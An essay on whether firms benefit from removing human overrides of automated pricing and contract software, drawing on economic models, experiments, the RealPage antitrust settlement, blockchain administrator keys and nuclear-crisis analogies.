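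The earlier paper also compared prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within the hour, one daily and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. Brown and MacKay estimated that differences in technology raised average prices by 5%, compared with a market where all five set prices simultaneously. The estimate depends on their model of how shoppers choose between retailers.

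### How one firm can force prices up

Speed or commitment alone raises prices modestly, but together they raise them much more. Brown and MacKay illustrate this with a market in which each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price, again with no costs. The table shows the outcome for each combination of speed and commitment, with each at its maximum where A has it. The last row shows what the firms would charge as a cartel maximising their joint profit.

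| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the fourth row, A's software charges 1.93 if B charges 2.15, and instantly switches to A's most profitable reply if B charges anything else. B's best alternative to 2.15 is 1.14, to which A replies with 1.05, leaving B with a profit of 0.76. B earns the same 0.76 by charging 2.15, so it has no reason to choose another price. Brown and MacKay call this a coercive equilibrium because A sets the terms and leaves B with no more than it could get by refusing them.

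A earns more than it would in a cartel with equal shares, because it has pushed B's price above the cartel level and gains some of B's customers. Buyers are worse off than under the cartel. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they pay, is about 2.25 with simultaneous pricing, 1.00 under the cartel and 0.97 under coercion. This worst case requires both parameters to be high. With full commitment, A earns more than its cartel share once α is above roughly 0.5, but B's price exceeds the cartel price only when α is above roughly 0.8. Competition weakens the effect gradually, and with ten slower rivals, prices are still 18% above the competitive level.

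The firms never have to agree on anything, which makes the case hard to fit under laws against price-fixing. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treat it as a separate kind of harm that arises in competitive markets without collusion.

An override would break the arrangement by removing B's assurance that A will hold its price when B obeys. With B charging 2.15, A's manager could drop A's price from 1.93 to 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21, while B's profit would fall from 0.76 to 0.17. A rival who expects this will not charge anything near 2.15, and the market returns to the third row of the table. A's threat would remain intact, because the punishment is by definition the most profitable reply to a rival who disobeys, so the manager has no reason to stop it.

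That depends on the punishment being profitable. Brown and MacKay also consider a harsher rule, under which A sells at cost whenever B disobeys, and find that it raises prices further. But A would earn nothing while punishing B, so a manager with an override would want to call off that punishment too, as a leader might call off a nuclear strike.

### Rivals who learn, and rivals with software

A pricing rule can work on a rival that knows nothing about it, whereas Schelling's commitments work only if the other side knows about them. Brown and MacKay simulate a firm B that tries slightly different prices and moves in whichever direction raises its profit. It doesn't consider why its profit changed, or even whether it has a competitor.

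Against this rival, A uses a rule that keeps its price at a fixed fraction of B's. Whenever B tries a low price, A's software lowers its price too, so B learns that price cuts are unprofitable and raises its price. If A reacts instantly, B's price settles at 1.73, compared with 1.00 under simultaneous pricing, and A earns more than its cartel share. In a simulation with α at 0.7, this took about 20 periods. Because B has no beliefs about A's manager, the ability to override the software does no harm unless the manager uses it. If the manager does, B's profit at the higher price would drop, and B would begin to lower its price again.

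The result also differs when both firms have fast software. Lamba and Zhuk (2022) study two sellers whose algorithms respond quickly to each other's prices but can be revised only at random times. They find that with only two possible prices and standard assumptions about profits, both sellers must end up at the monopoly price.

The first example shows part of the reason. Suppose its two firms can charge only 1 or 0.667. Each earns 0.5 if both charge the higher price and 0.444 if both charge the lower. If only one charges the lower price, it earns 0.556 and its rival earns 0.333. When the firms choose simultaneously, each earns more by charging the lower price, whatever the other does. But if each firm's software matches the other's price almost at once, a firm that undercuts earns 0.556 only for a moment and then 0.444. A manager who cuts the price by hand triggers the same response from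 the rival's software, so the firm has little reason to use its override.

Matthew Leisten, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, studies managers' overrides in a 2024 working paper, *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans*. Brown and MacKay group it with papers by Salcedo (2015) and Levine (2024) that study commitment without a speed advantage. In the worked duopoly, that kind of commitment raises A's profit by less than half a per cent. If a manager's judgement is worth more than that, perhaps because the software misses a change in demand, A should keep the override. But when A already has the fastest software, adding full commitment raises its profit by almost half, from 0.82 to 1.21 in Brown and MacKay's example.

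### Why a firm has less reason to keep the veto

A firm that removes the human veto risks setting absurd prices, whereas a nuclear power that does so risks letting a false warning start a war. According to Simon Business School's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a book about the biology of flies was on sale on Amazon for $23,698,655.93 in 2011. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round raised the price by about 27%, and at that rate a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds. Either seller could have stopped this by entering a new price. Underpricing a product can lose a firm significant money, but the firm can correct the price the same day and survive.

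Firms can also learn from experience in a way that nuclear powers can't. A retailer with thousands of products can try a rule on a few of them, watch how rivals react and adjust the rule. Its rivals can see from its record whether it keeps to the rule, so it doesn't have to convince them that nobody can override it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both nuclear powers had a reason to want an agreement, because each would have been safer if they had both kept their vetoes. Competing firms have no such reason. In the duopoly example, B gains when A gives up its override, and in the coercive case B earns 0.76 whether or not A has one. Customers bear the cost, and they have no part in either firm's decision.

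Some firms keep an override anyway. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how managers at the online retailer Zalando can overrule the algorithms that price most of its products. The option may even encourage automation. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants handed over pricing more often when they could override the software.

An online marketplace can determine how firmly its sellers are committed to their pricing rules, because it can control how often they update prices and switch rules. Brown and MacKay calculate what such a platform would choose in their example. If it cared only about the sellers' total profit, it would give one of them full commitment and a speed advantage of about 0.8. If it gave buyers' gains half the weight of profits, it would choose a commitment of 0.71 and a speed advantage of 0.23. If it weighted the two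 equally, it would allow neither commitment nor a speed advantage. In terms of overrides, this last platform would want sellers to be able to change their prices by hand at any time, because a promise to keep prices high can't raise them if the seller can break it.

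## What happens in markets when people can override the price

In Brown and MacKay's models, a firm with fast pricing software earns more if its managers can't change the price by hand, because rivals then trust the firm to keep the price high. Unlike the firms in these models, real managers may distrust the software, and real rivals may undercut its price even when doing so costs them money.

### An experiment with and without the override

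Hans-Theo Normann, Nina Rulié, Olaf Stypa and Tobias Werner tested this on 300 participants in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025). Each participant ran one of two firms selling the same product to 60 simulated customers. In every round both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Customers bought from the cheaper firm, split evenly if the prices were equal, and would not pay more than 4. Production cost nothing, so two firms that both charged 4 earned 120 each. If one firm charged 3 instead, it took every customer and earned 180, while its rival earned nothing. After each round the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Everyone played five games and changed partners between them.

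A third of the participants set prices themselves. Another third could hand pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, but could not take it back until the game ended. The rest could also adopt the algorithm, but it only filled in a suggested price, which they could change in any round.

The algorithm had learned its strategy in simulations against other algorithms. It charges 4 as long as both firms do. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm drops to 1, and it returns to 4 only after a round in which both firms charged 1. A rival that undercuts it earns 180 and then 30, a total of 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for charging 4 both times. All the participants practised against the algorithm beforehand.

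The table shows how often participants adopted the algorithm and the average market price, which is the lower of the two firms' prices.

| | Adopted the algorithm | Price in first game | Price in last game | Price over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People set prices | – | 2.52 | 3.12 | 2.77 |
| Full delegation | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| Suggestions with an override | 82% | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

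Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across the games and fell over time in both algorithmic groups. Normann and colleagues write in their abstract that prices in both groups were lower than in the all-human baseline. For full delegation, that was clearly true only in the last game. In the first game, full delegation produced a higher price than the baseline, and over all five games the difference was not statistically significant.

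Full delegation worked very well when both firms chose it, because the price stayed at 4 throughout. After the first game, this happened in only about a quarter of the markets. In about half, only one firm had delegated, and the human at the other firm often attacked. In 35% of these mixed markets, the human undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. Someone who does this consistently earns 105 a round instead of 120, but leaves the algorithm's owner with 15. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted to beat their rival, even if that meant earning less themselves.

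Nobody could call off the algorithm's threat, and the participants had seen it carried out in practice, so they had little reason to doubt it. Many defied it anyway. A credible threat deters people who care only about their own payoff, but it may fail against someone who will accept a loss to make a rival lose more. The people who delegated to the algorithm seem to have learned from this. In the first game, 59% of those who faced a human earned less than two humans typically earned against each other, which gave them a reason not to delegate again.

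When the algorithm suggested a price of 4, participants followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game, and their downward changes averaged 2.2. When it suggested the punishment price of 1, between 32% and 43% of them charged more. This apparent leniency prolonged the price war, because the algorithm kept suggesting 1 until both firms charged it in the same round. In one case that took 21 rounds.

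These results are mixed evidence for the claim that firms want the override gone. Two participants who had both delegated fully earned 120 each per round, while two who both had the algorithm with an override earned 69, so pairs did much better without the override. But people were much readier to use the algorithm when they could overrule it, which suggests that many either didn't see that gain or didn't trust their rival to help them get it. The experiment can't show which arrangement they would have chosen, because each participant saw only one.

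Participants also could not announce that they had committed to the algorithm, so their rivals had to infer it from the prices. When asked afterwards how likely it was that their rival had used the algorithm, participants in the full-delegation group said 81% on average if the rival had and 38% if not. In the override group, the figures were 59% and 46%. This fits the theory that rivals find it harder to tell what a firm is doing when it can overrule its software. In this experiment, though, firms gained little from being easy to read because so many rivals attacked.

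*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, a theoretical paper from the same year, suggests that one person pricing by hand can be enough to bring down high prices. In its model, several AI agents follow strategies that are in equilibrium with one another and can keep prices above the competitive level. A person then starts pricing by hand with a "no-regret" strategy, which over time does about as well as the best single fixed price would have done in hindsight. The price falls, though generally not all the way to the competitive level. It comes close if there are many AI agents or several people pricing by hand.

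In Brown and MacKay's simulation, by contrast, one firm's software pushed up the prices of a rival that learned by trial and error. That firm had chosen its pricing rule to exploit such a rival, whereas the AI agents' strategies are suited to each other. A pricing rule that works well against other software may therefore do badly when a person takes over.

### Whether pricing rules bind in practice

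Economists rarely see whether a firm's managers can override its software, but they can see how prices move. Three studies of real markets suggest that firms leave their rules alone long enough for rivals to respond to them.

Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. According to Normann and colleagues' summary, margins in markets with two stations were significantly higher when both used an algorithm. When only one did, margins were about the same as under human pricing. This counts somewhat against the idea that a single firm can force prices up by committing to a rule. It fits better with Lamba and Zhuk's model, in which two fast algorithms make undercutting unprofitable for both firms.

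Leon Musolff's study of Amazon sellers shows how rivals can exploit a predictable pricing rule. Many sellers use software that keeps their price just below a competitor's, which drives prices down. Some sellers respond by programming their own software to raise the price at regular intervals, often at night, so that their competitors' software raises prices too. This works only if nobody at the competing firm steps in to keep the price where it was.

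*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, by David Byrne and co-authors, provides the closest real test of commitment. Australian petrol retailers had been sharing frequent, detailed price data through a private service. An antitrust settlement then cut one retailer off from the data while its rivals kept theirs. Competition softened and margins rose. A retailer that can't see its rivals' prices can't react quickly to them, so they can treat its price as more or less fixed, like the price leader in Brown and MacKay's models. Losing the data was enough to commit the retailer, even though its managers could still change prices whenever they liked, because they no longer had the information they needed to judge when a change was worthwhile.

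### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

A firm may also want to limit overrides because its managers make bad decisions, whatever its rivals believe. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments that tested this on around 700,000 products at the fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four authors worked.

Zalando's software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts and picks the one it expects to be most profitable, subject to a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can override it with a deeper discount. They can't raise a price, and they set the same discount in every country. During the study period, overridden prices made up about 7% of daily prices and 7% of profits, but 15% of revenue.

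Managers may know things that are missing from the software's data, such as a sudden change in fashion. They may also be overconfident or overlook differences between countries. The experiments measured the net effect of overrides by blocking them for some products and allowing them for others.

The first experiment ran for 15 days in 12 countries and covered about 33,000 products. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of the managers' discounts that the software predicted would do worst. The managers didn't know the company was blocking some of their discounts. Blocking them raised prices by about 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profit on these products rose by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because the products earned little with the discounts. In one half of this sample, the products would have lost money on average without the blocking.

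The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked every override, good or bad, for products in the treatment group. Across all products, this had no statistically significant effect on profit. Among products that managers had tried to discount, prices rose by about 14% and revenue fell by 38%. Profit on these products fell by an estimated 13%, which was also not statistically significant.

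The average combines good and bad overrides. Blocking the overrides that the software predicted to be the better half reduced profit on those products by about 32%, so those overrides were valuable. Blocking the other half raised profit by about 10%, though that could be chance. Huelden and colleagues therefore recommend keeping human overrides but using the software's forecast to stop the worst ones.

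Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. Managers told the researchers that they often cut prices to clear excess stock, and the benefit may come later in the season. The experiments also didn't measure how competitors responded to Zalando's higher prices. If rivals had gradually raised theirs too, as commitment is supposed to make them do, blocking the discounts might be worth more than the study found.

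### Advice that exaggerates

At Zalando the software's price takes effect unless a manager intervenes. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels where the software's price takes effect only if a manager accepts it. An outside company's software recommended room prices, and a manager could accept them with one click or go through several screens to enter a different price.

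The managers changed the price of a given room on a given date only about once a month, while the software updated its recommendation four times as often. When they changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if it had changed by more than 10%. When they entered their own price, it moved by only 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation.

Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which changing a price takes a manager's time and attention but takes the software no effort. The software company wants prices to change more often than the manager does, so it exaggerates the changes it recommends, because managers find bigger changes harder to ignore. They estimate that the recommendations overstated changes by a factor of about 1.2. If the software's data supported raising a €100 room to €110, it would recommend €112. A manager who accepts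 sets a price that is slightly too high, but sets it sooner.

Garcia and colleagues infer the exaggeration from the pattern of prices, not from the software's code. Their estimate depends on several assumptions, including that the software stretches every change by the same factor, and it ranges from 1.05 to 1.5 across hotels. Still, the model explains why managers would readily copy big changes but only partly trust the recommendations when they took the time to think.

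Based on the model's estimates, the override appears to have cost these hotels money. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1% to 2%. Letting the software set prices on its own would have reduced it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would have come from changing prices more often, and another 10% from removing the software's reason to exaggerate. The managers had useful information of their own, sometimes very precise, but they rarely found it worth the effort to use.

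As far as these two studies show, neither Zalando nor the hotels had a reason related to rivals for dropping the override. Zalando would gain by blocking discounts that lose money, and the hotels by not waiting for a busy manager. There are few studies of firms removing an override to influence a competitor. The Australian retailer that lost its data is the closest case in effect, but the loss came from a legal settlement, and the retailer was not trying to look committed.

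### Rental software and the pressure against overrides

Some pricing companies offer a compromise in which the software applies small changes automatically and a person has to approve larger ones. A version of this feature became part of an antitrust case against RealPage, the largest US supplier of software for setting apartment rents, based in Texas. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. It accused them of sharing confidential data through the software and using it to keep their rents in line with one another.

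RealPage's "auto accept" feature lets a landlord set limits, such as a maximum rise or fall, and then applies any recommended rent within them without anyone's approval. If the limit were 3% a day, a recommended rise of 2% would take effect automatically, but one of 5% would need approval. Rises of 3% a day for a week would compound to 23%, so a landlord might want a weekly limit as well.

When the Justice Department announced the suit, it alleged that RealPage encouraged landlords to follow its software's recommendations by using auto accept and having pricing advisers monitor compliance. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the later settlement, also alleges that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling.

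RealPage and the landlords who use its software have a different motive for discouraging overrides than Zalando or the hotels. If many landlords follow the same software, a landlord who overrides it to cut the rent can fill empty flats at the others' expense. Each landlord would therefore like its competitors to follow the recommendations, and RealPage can sell more software if following them is profitable. Pressure against overrides serves the same purpose as monitoring in a cartel, where members watch each other for secret discounts.

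The Justice Department alleges that the director of revenue management at the landlord Greystar shared its standard auto-accept settings with a rival, Willow Bridge, after the director's counterpart there asked for them. The settings included the daily and weekly limits and the days on which Greystar used the feature. A rival would need this kind of knowledge to count on Greystar's commitment. But the Justice Department presented the exchange as sharing sensitive information and did not claim that Greystar wanted to reassure its rival. Willow Bridge may have wanted to copy the settings.

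RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Several terms in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) protect the override:

- Each landlord must set its own limits for auto accept.
- RealPage may not prohibit or discourage landlords from rejecting or overriding a recommended rent, or make it harder for them to do so.
- It may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or its own staff for getting them to accept.

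A landlord may still use the software to record why its staff overrode a recommendation, so it can keep pressuring them. Other terms restrict the use of competitors' confidential data and require RealPage to let recommendations fall as far below the floor as they can rise above the ceiling. An independent monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

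These terms protect tenants by making it easier for a landlord to break any commitment to high rents. But they don't require anyone to use the override. The hotel managers could also reject every recommendation, but when they changed a price they usually clicked "accept". The restrictions on competitors' data may therefore do more to lower rents than the right to reject a recommendation.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement, Dixon (2026) reported in May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. It covers only the federal government's claims against RealPage. North Carolina was continuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. A group of states also asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the deal had made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage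 Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In July the federal government also filed a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge. Renters sued dozens of landlords too, and in October 2026 a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, according to Monterose (2026) in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*.

States have also passed their own laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal to coerce anyone into adopting a price recommended by an algorithm that competitors share. It applies to all industries, so it protects a shopkeeper's freedom to override the price as well as a landlord's. A New York law signed in October 2025 goes further for housing. It bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that pools data from several owners, even if nobody pressured them to accept it.

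## Blockchain contracts that nobody can stop

Some businesses on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, advertise that nobody can overrule their software, whereas landlords and petrol stations rarely advertise whether a person can overrule their pricing software. The blockchain businesses offer smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that hold money and move it by fixed rules. A lending contract, for example, takes deposits, makes loans and pays interest without a bank. The businesses make this promise to customers, who want to know that nobody will change the rules or take their money.

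### What a key can do

The people who launch a contract can keep some control over it through an administrator key, a secret code that proves an instruction comes from them. The key may let its holder pause the contract, replace its code or withdraw funds.

OWASP's *Proxy & Upgradeability Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that an upgradeable contract holds the money in one part and the rules in another, replaceable part. Whoever controls upgrades can change the rules without moving the money. A pause function stops some or all of a contract's operations. A time lock delays an approved change before it takes effect. According to the 2026 paper *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications*, this gives users time to withdraw their money before a change that would hurt them. An immutable contract has none of these controls, so even its author cannot alter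 or stop it.

Customers have reason to worry when the operator holds a key to the contract. Suppose a contract holds $100 million and earns its operator 0.5% a year in fees, or $500,000. An operator who stole the deposits would get the equivalent of 200 years of fees. Fear of prison or of losing a good reputation may restrain the operator, but customers often know little about who the operator is.

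Suppose a deposit earns 3% a year, the alternative is cash that earns nothing, and a failure would take the whole deposit. The deposit is worthwhile if the yearly chance of failure is below 3/103, or 2.9%. If customers see a 4% chance that somebody will misuse the key, they stay away. Destroying the key removes that risk but also prevents anyone from repairing a fault. If the code has a 1.5% yearly chance of a ruinous fault, and a keyholder would catch two faults in three, the yearly risk is 1.5% for the immutable contract and 0.5% plus the risk of misuse for the contract with a key. Customers should prefer the immutable contract only if they think the risk of misuse is above 1%.

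### Checking who holds the key

Anyone can read the code of a public contract, so a claim to have given up control is much easier to check than it is for a launch computer, which a nuclear rival cannot inspect for a hidden override. Checking still takes some care. Tesseract Academy (2026) traced control of 656 contracts. Many contracts have a standard query that returns the owner's account, but for 390 contracts it returned a different account from the one with the power to upgrade. For 556 contracts, the account listed as administrator was only the first link in a chain, often leading to another contract and then to a group of signatories or a voting system. Another 37 contracts kept their upgrade settings outside the usual place.

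A patient reader can follow such a chain on the public ledger, but the ledger does not show whether five signatories are five independent people, or how freely they would act together. Voting systems have a similar problem. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined 48 large organisations that govern contracts through voting tokens. It found that features meant to make voting safer or easier, such as vote delegation, can concentrate power in practice. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that nearly all the 48 governance contracts it reviewed differ in some respect, so a customer who understands one still has to read the next.

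By number, most contracts give no one the power to upgrade them. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that only 3% of 44 million contracts were upgradeable through the usual two-part design. Its explanations include both a preference for predictable contracts and the difficulty of building upgradeable ones, so the figure does not show that 97% of developers wanted to bind themselves. Owners who have the power also seldom use it. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) counted 830,387 upgradeable contracts on two blockchains and found that only about 10% had ever changed.

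The newest count covers large contracts, which matter more to customers. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of the danger from future quantum computers, looked in March at the 500 contracts with the most ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. At least 70 of them, holding about 2.5 million ether, were subject to an administrator key. The study identified these from public records of upgrades and changes of owner. That method misses unusual arrangements, and it may include some contracts whose owners have since given up their keys, because giving up a key can leave the same record.

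It also found that administrator keys control about $200 billion in stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a fixed value, such as one dollar) and other tokenised assets. Customers evidently accept keys on these assets. The reserves behind a stablecoin are held outside the blockchain, in a bank or in securities, so customers have to trust a company whether or not its code can be changed. An issuer's power to freeze tokens can also help victims of theft. Removing the key adds the most credibility to a promise when the contract itself holds everything it owes.

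### The DAO: an override from outside

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose token holders were to vote on what it financed. On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to drain it. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained the method that day in a notice, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). The fund had a "split" function that let members leave with their share. The attacker called it again from inside the first call, so the contract paid out many times in one transaction. *Posts from June 2016* (2016), on the blockchain researchers' blog Hacking Distributed, put the theft at more than $50 million.

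The fund's rules also prevented the attacker from withdrawing the stolen ether, which had gone into an offshoot of the fund, for about 27 days. Ethereum's developers proposed using that time to introduce software that would block withdrawals from the fund and its offshoots. The researchers at Hacking Distributed then found that this would expose Ethereum to attacks that could overload it, and urged a quicker decision on a hard fork. A hard fork changes the ledger's own rules and splits the blockchain if some users refuse the change.

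In *To fork or not to fork*, Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could decide whether to fork. The developers used an online vote to choose the default setting in the foundation's software.

The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft began. It moved about 12 million ether, including money that friendly hackers had rescued from the fund, to a contract where token holders could reclaim their investment. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers then maintained the ledger, were running the new version. Investors had already collected about 4.5 million ether. People who objected kept the old version running, and it survives as Ethereum Classic.

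Nothing in the fund's code allowed this. The people who ran the ledger changed what it recorded, so even an immutable contract binds its owner only as long as they do not change the record. But this override was hard to use, because it took weeks of public argument and the cooperation of most miners, and it split the blockchain in two. Customers could not expect the same response to every theft, and Buterin advised contract authors to keep most contracts below about $10 million until the community had more experience with such errors.

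No such rescue followed a smaller theft in June 2026, when attackers took more than $2 million from Aztec Connect, a service that its developer, Aztec Labs, had retired three years earlier. The Defiant, a news site, reported that the company held no administrator keys and could not pause the contracts, upgrade them or reverse the transactions. Because it had given up its keys, the company could not break its promise not to interfere, even to help its customers.

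### Compound: a delay that blocked the repair

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, had chosen a middle course. Holders of its COMP token could change the contracts, but only after a review, a vote and a time lock that together took at least seven days. According to Blockworks, a news site, the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code and to move the founding company out of the main decision-making role.

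Proposal 62, an upgrade to Compound approved by a vote of 729,781 to 0, took effect on 29 September 2021. It was meant to improve how Compound paid its users rewards in COMP, but a bug let some of them claim far too much. That evening, The Block published *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Customers' deposits were safe, but nobody could stop the payments immediately.

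The wait made the loss larger. The faulty contract held about 280,000 COMP when the bug went live, according to Tally, a newsletter on this kind of governance, but more tokens kept arriving from a reserve. Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug* reports that somebody triggered a transfer of another $68.8 million before the repair. In its own account in October, Compound (2021) put the results at:

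- 163,000 COMP wrongly claimed and later returned
- about 130,000 left unclaimed in the contract
- about 200,000 still missing

Together that is about 490,000 COMP, roughly 75% more than the contract held at the start. Tally valued the missing tokens at around $60 million.

The delay explains only part of the nine days that the fault lasted. Within hours of the discovery, a member submitted Proposal 63 to stop the payments temporarily. It won the vote, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collected COMP automatically. Some voters had opposed it because they cared more about keeping those services running than about the remaining tokens. Proposal 64, which did not break those services, took effect on 8 October.

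Compound's rival Aave had emergency powers that could bypass its normal procedure. A similar power might have saved many of Compound's tokens, but it would have made Compound depend on the few people who held it, which its process was designed to avoid. The error also came from an upgrade, made with the same power that the delay was meant to safeguard. An immutable contract would have kept the old reward system, which had less serious faults.

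### The key as a target

Even a customer who trusts the operator has to worry that someone else might obtain the key. The security firm Blockaid counted $1.1 billion stolen in 212 cryptocurrency incidents in the first half of 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026). Misuse of privileged keys accounted for about $790 million, close to three-quarters of the money. Attacks on code made up nearly four in five incidents but usually took much less.

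The trend may be recent. *DeFi-проекты потеряли $1,3 млрд из-за взломов в 2026 году* (2026), in the Russian computer security magazine Xakep, reports that stolen keys and administrator access overtook contract flaws that year as the main cause of losses for the first time. Its main example is Drift, a trading service that lost $285 million on 1 April. The attackers spent months posing as a trading firm and met Drift's developers in person. They obtained approvals that members of Drift's security council had signed in advance, and used them to register a fake token, control its reported price, deposit it as collateral and withdraw real assets within minutes. Auditors had noticed the weakness in 2024 but rated it minor because only an administrator could exploit it.

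These figures show that a human override can be the easiest way for thieves to get in, especially when auditors have already checked the code. They don't show that a contract with a key is more dangerous than one without, because thieves target large sums and contracts with keys hold much of the money. A fair comparison would need losses per dollar held in each kind of contract over several years, since two thefts in April made up more than half of the half-year total.

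### Delays, shared keys and pause powers

Most compromises between a full key and no key divide the key's power, delay its use or limit what it can do. Sharing a key among several people guards against one who is dishonest or careless. Suppose a contract needs three signatures out of five, and each signatory has an independent 5% chance of falling for a trick. The chance that at least three do is about 0.12%. If there is also a 1% chance that one trick works on everybody, the risk rises to about 1.1%, and adding signatories hardly reduces it. Molly White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a service that needed 100 of its 150 operators to sign and changed its key every three days, yet somebody stole $12 million with a valid signature. Chainflip said it had found and fixed the cause but did not publish it.

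A delay protects customers from a harmful change and may expose a fraudulent one, but it also holds up repairs. Its effect depends on whether it restricts the person doing the harm or the person trying to stop it. In the DAO case, the delay helped the rescuers because it applied to the thief. In the Compound case, it held up the rescuers while users kept claiming.

A pause can take effect faster, but often not fast enough. White also recorded a theft of nearly $3.43 million from a fund run by K3 Capital, in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack*. The attackers emptied the fund within minutes, but the company paused it only 40 minutes after the first transactions. A pause is more useful against a slow leak such as Compound's. The power to pause also has to be narrow. According to the quantum study, some "guardian" accounts can do more than pause, including freezing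 users' funds or skipping a time delay to insert new code. Someone who steals the key to such an account has nearly all of an administrator's powers.

A contract can therefore let a few people pause it quickly but delay any changes to it. Thieves who steal the power to pause it can block withdrawals but can't take the money. If they steal the power to change it, customers have time to notice and withdraw their money. Customers must still trust whoever can pause the contract not to hold their money hostage.

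This compromise works better for promises than for threats. Customers usually want somebody to stop a contract that malfunctions, so a narrow pause power does little to reduce their trust in the operator. A rival facing an automated punishment wants somebody to stop it even when it is working correctly, and a narrow pause power is enough for the rival to bet that somebody will. A delay works better for threats than a pause power does. An owner who must give a week's notice before switching off a machine can't call off a punishment in the middle of a crisis, which makes the threat credible if the rival believes that the notice period is real.

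## People who did not launch: nuclear false alarms and crises

Several times since 1945, people have held back when a warning or an order pointed towards nuclear use. Those who want to keep the human veto cite these cases because a machine might have carried out the mistake. A rival might also take them as a reason to bet that people will hold back. Both arguments depend on what these people did, and few of them refused an order. Most recognised a false alarm by following normal procedure, or persuaded a superior to wait.

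### Submarine B-59

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo (National Security Archive, 2022). On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make one of them, B-59, surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but nobody told the submarines (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, *Too Close for Comfort*, 2014). The US Navy did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo (Burr and Blanton, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2002).

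The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. In his version, which Mozgovoi (2002) published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that he would "blast them now". He then consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. According to *Papers*, a 2002 news report in the Lawrence Journal-World, Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared, and Arkhipov told him that the condition for firing it, a ruptured hull, had not been met.

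Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told the story differently in 2012. In his version B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries, and the American ships and aircraft convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

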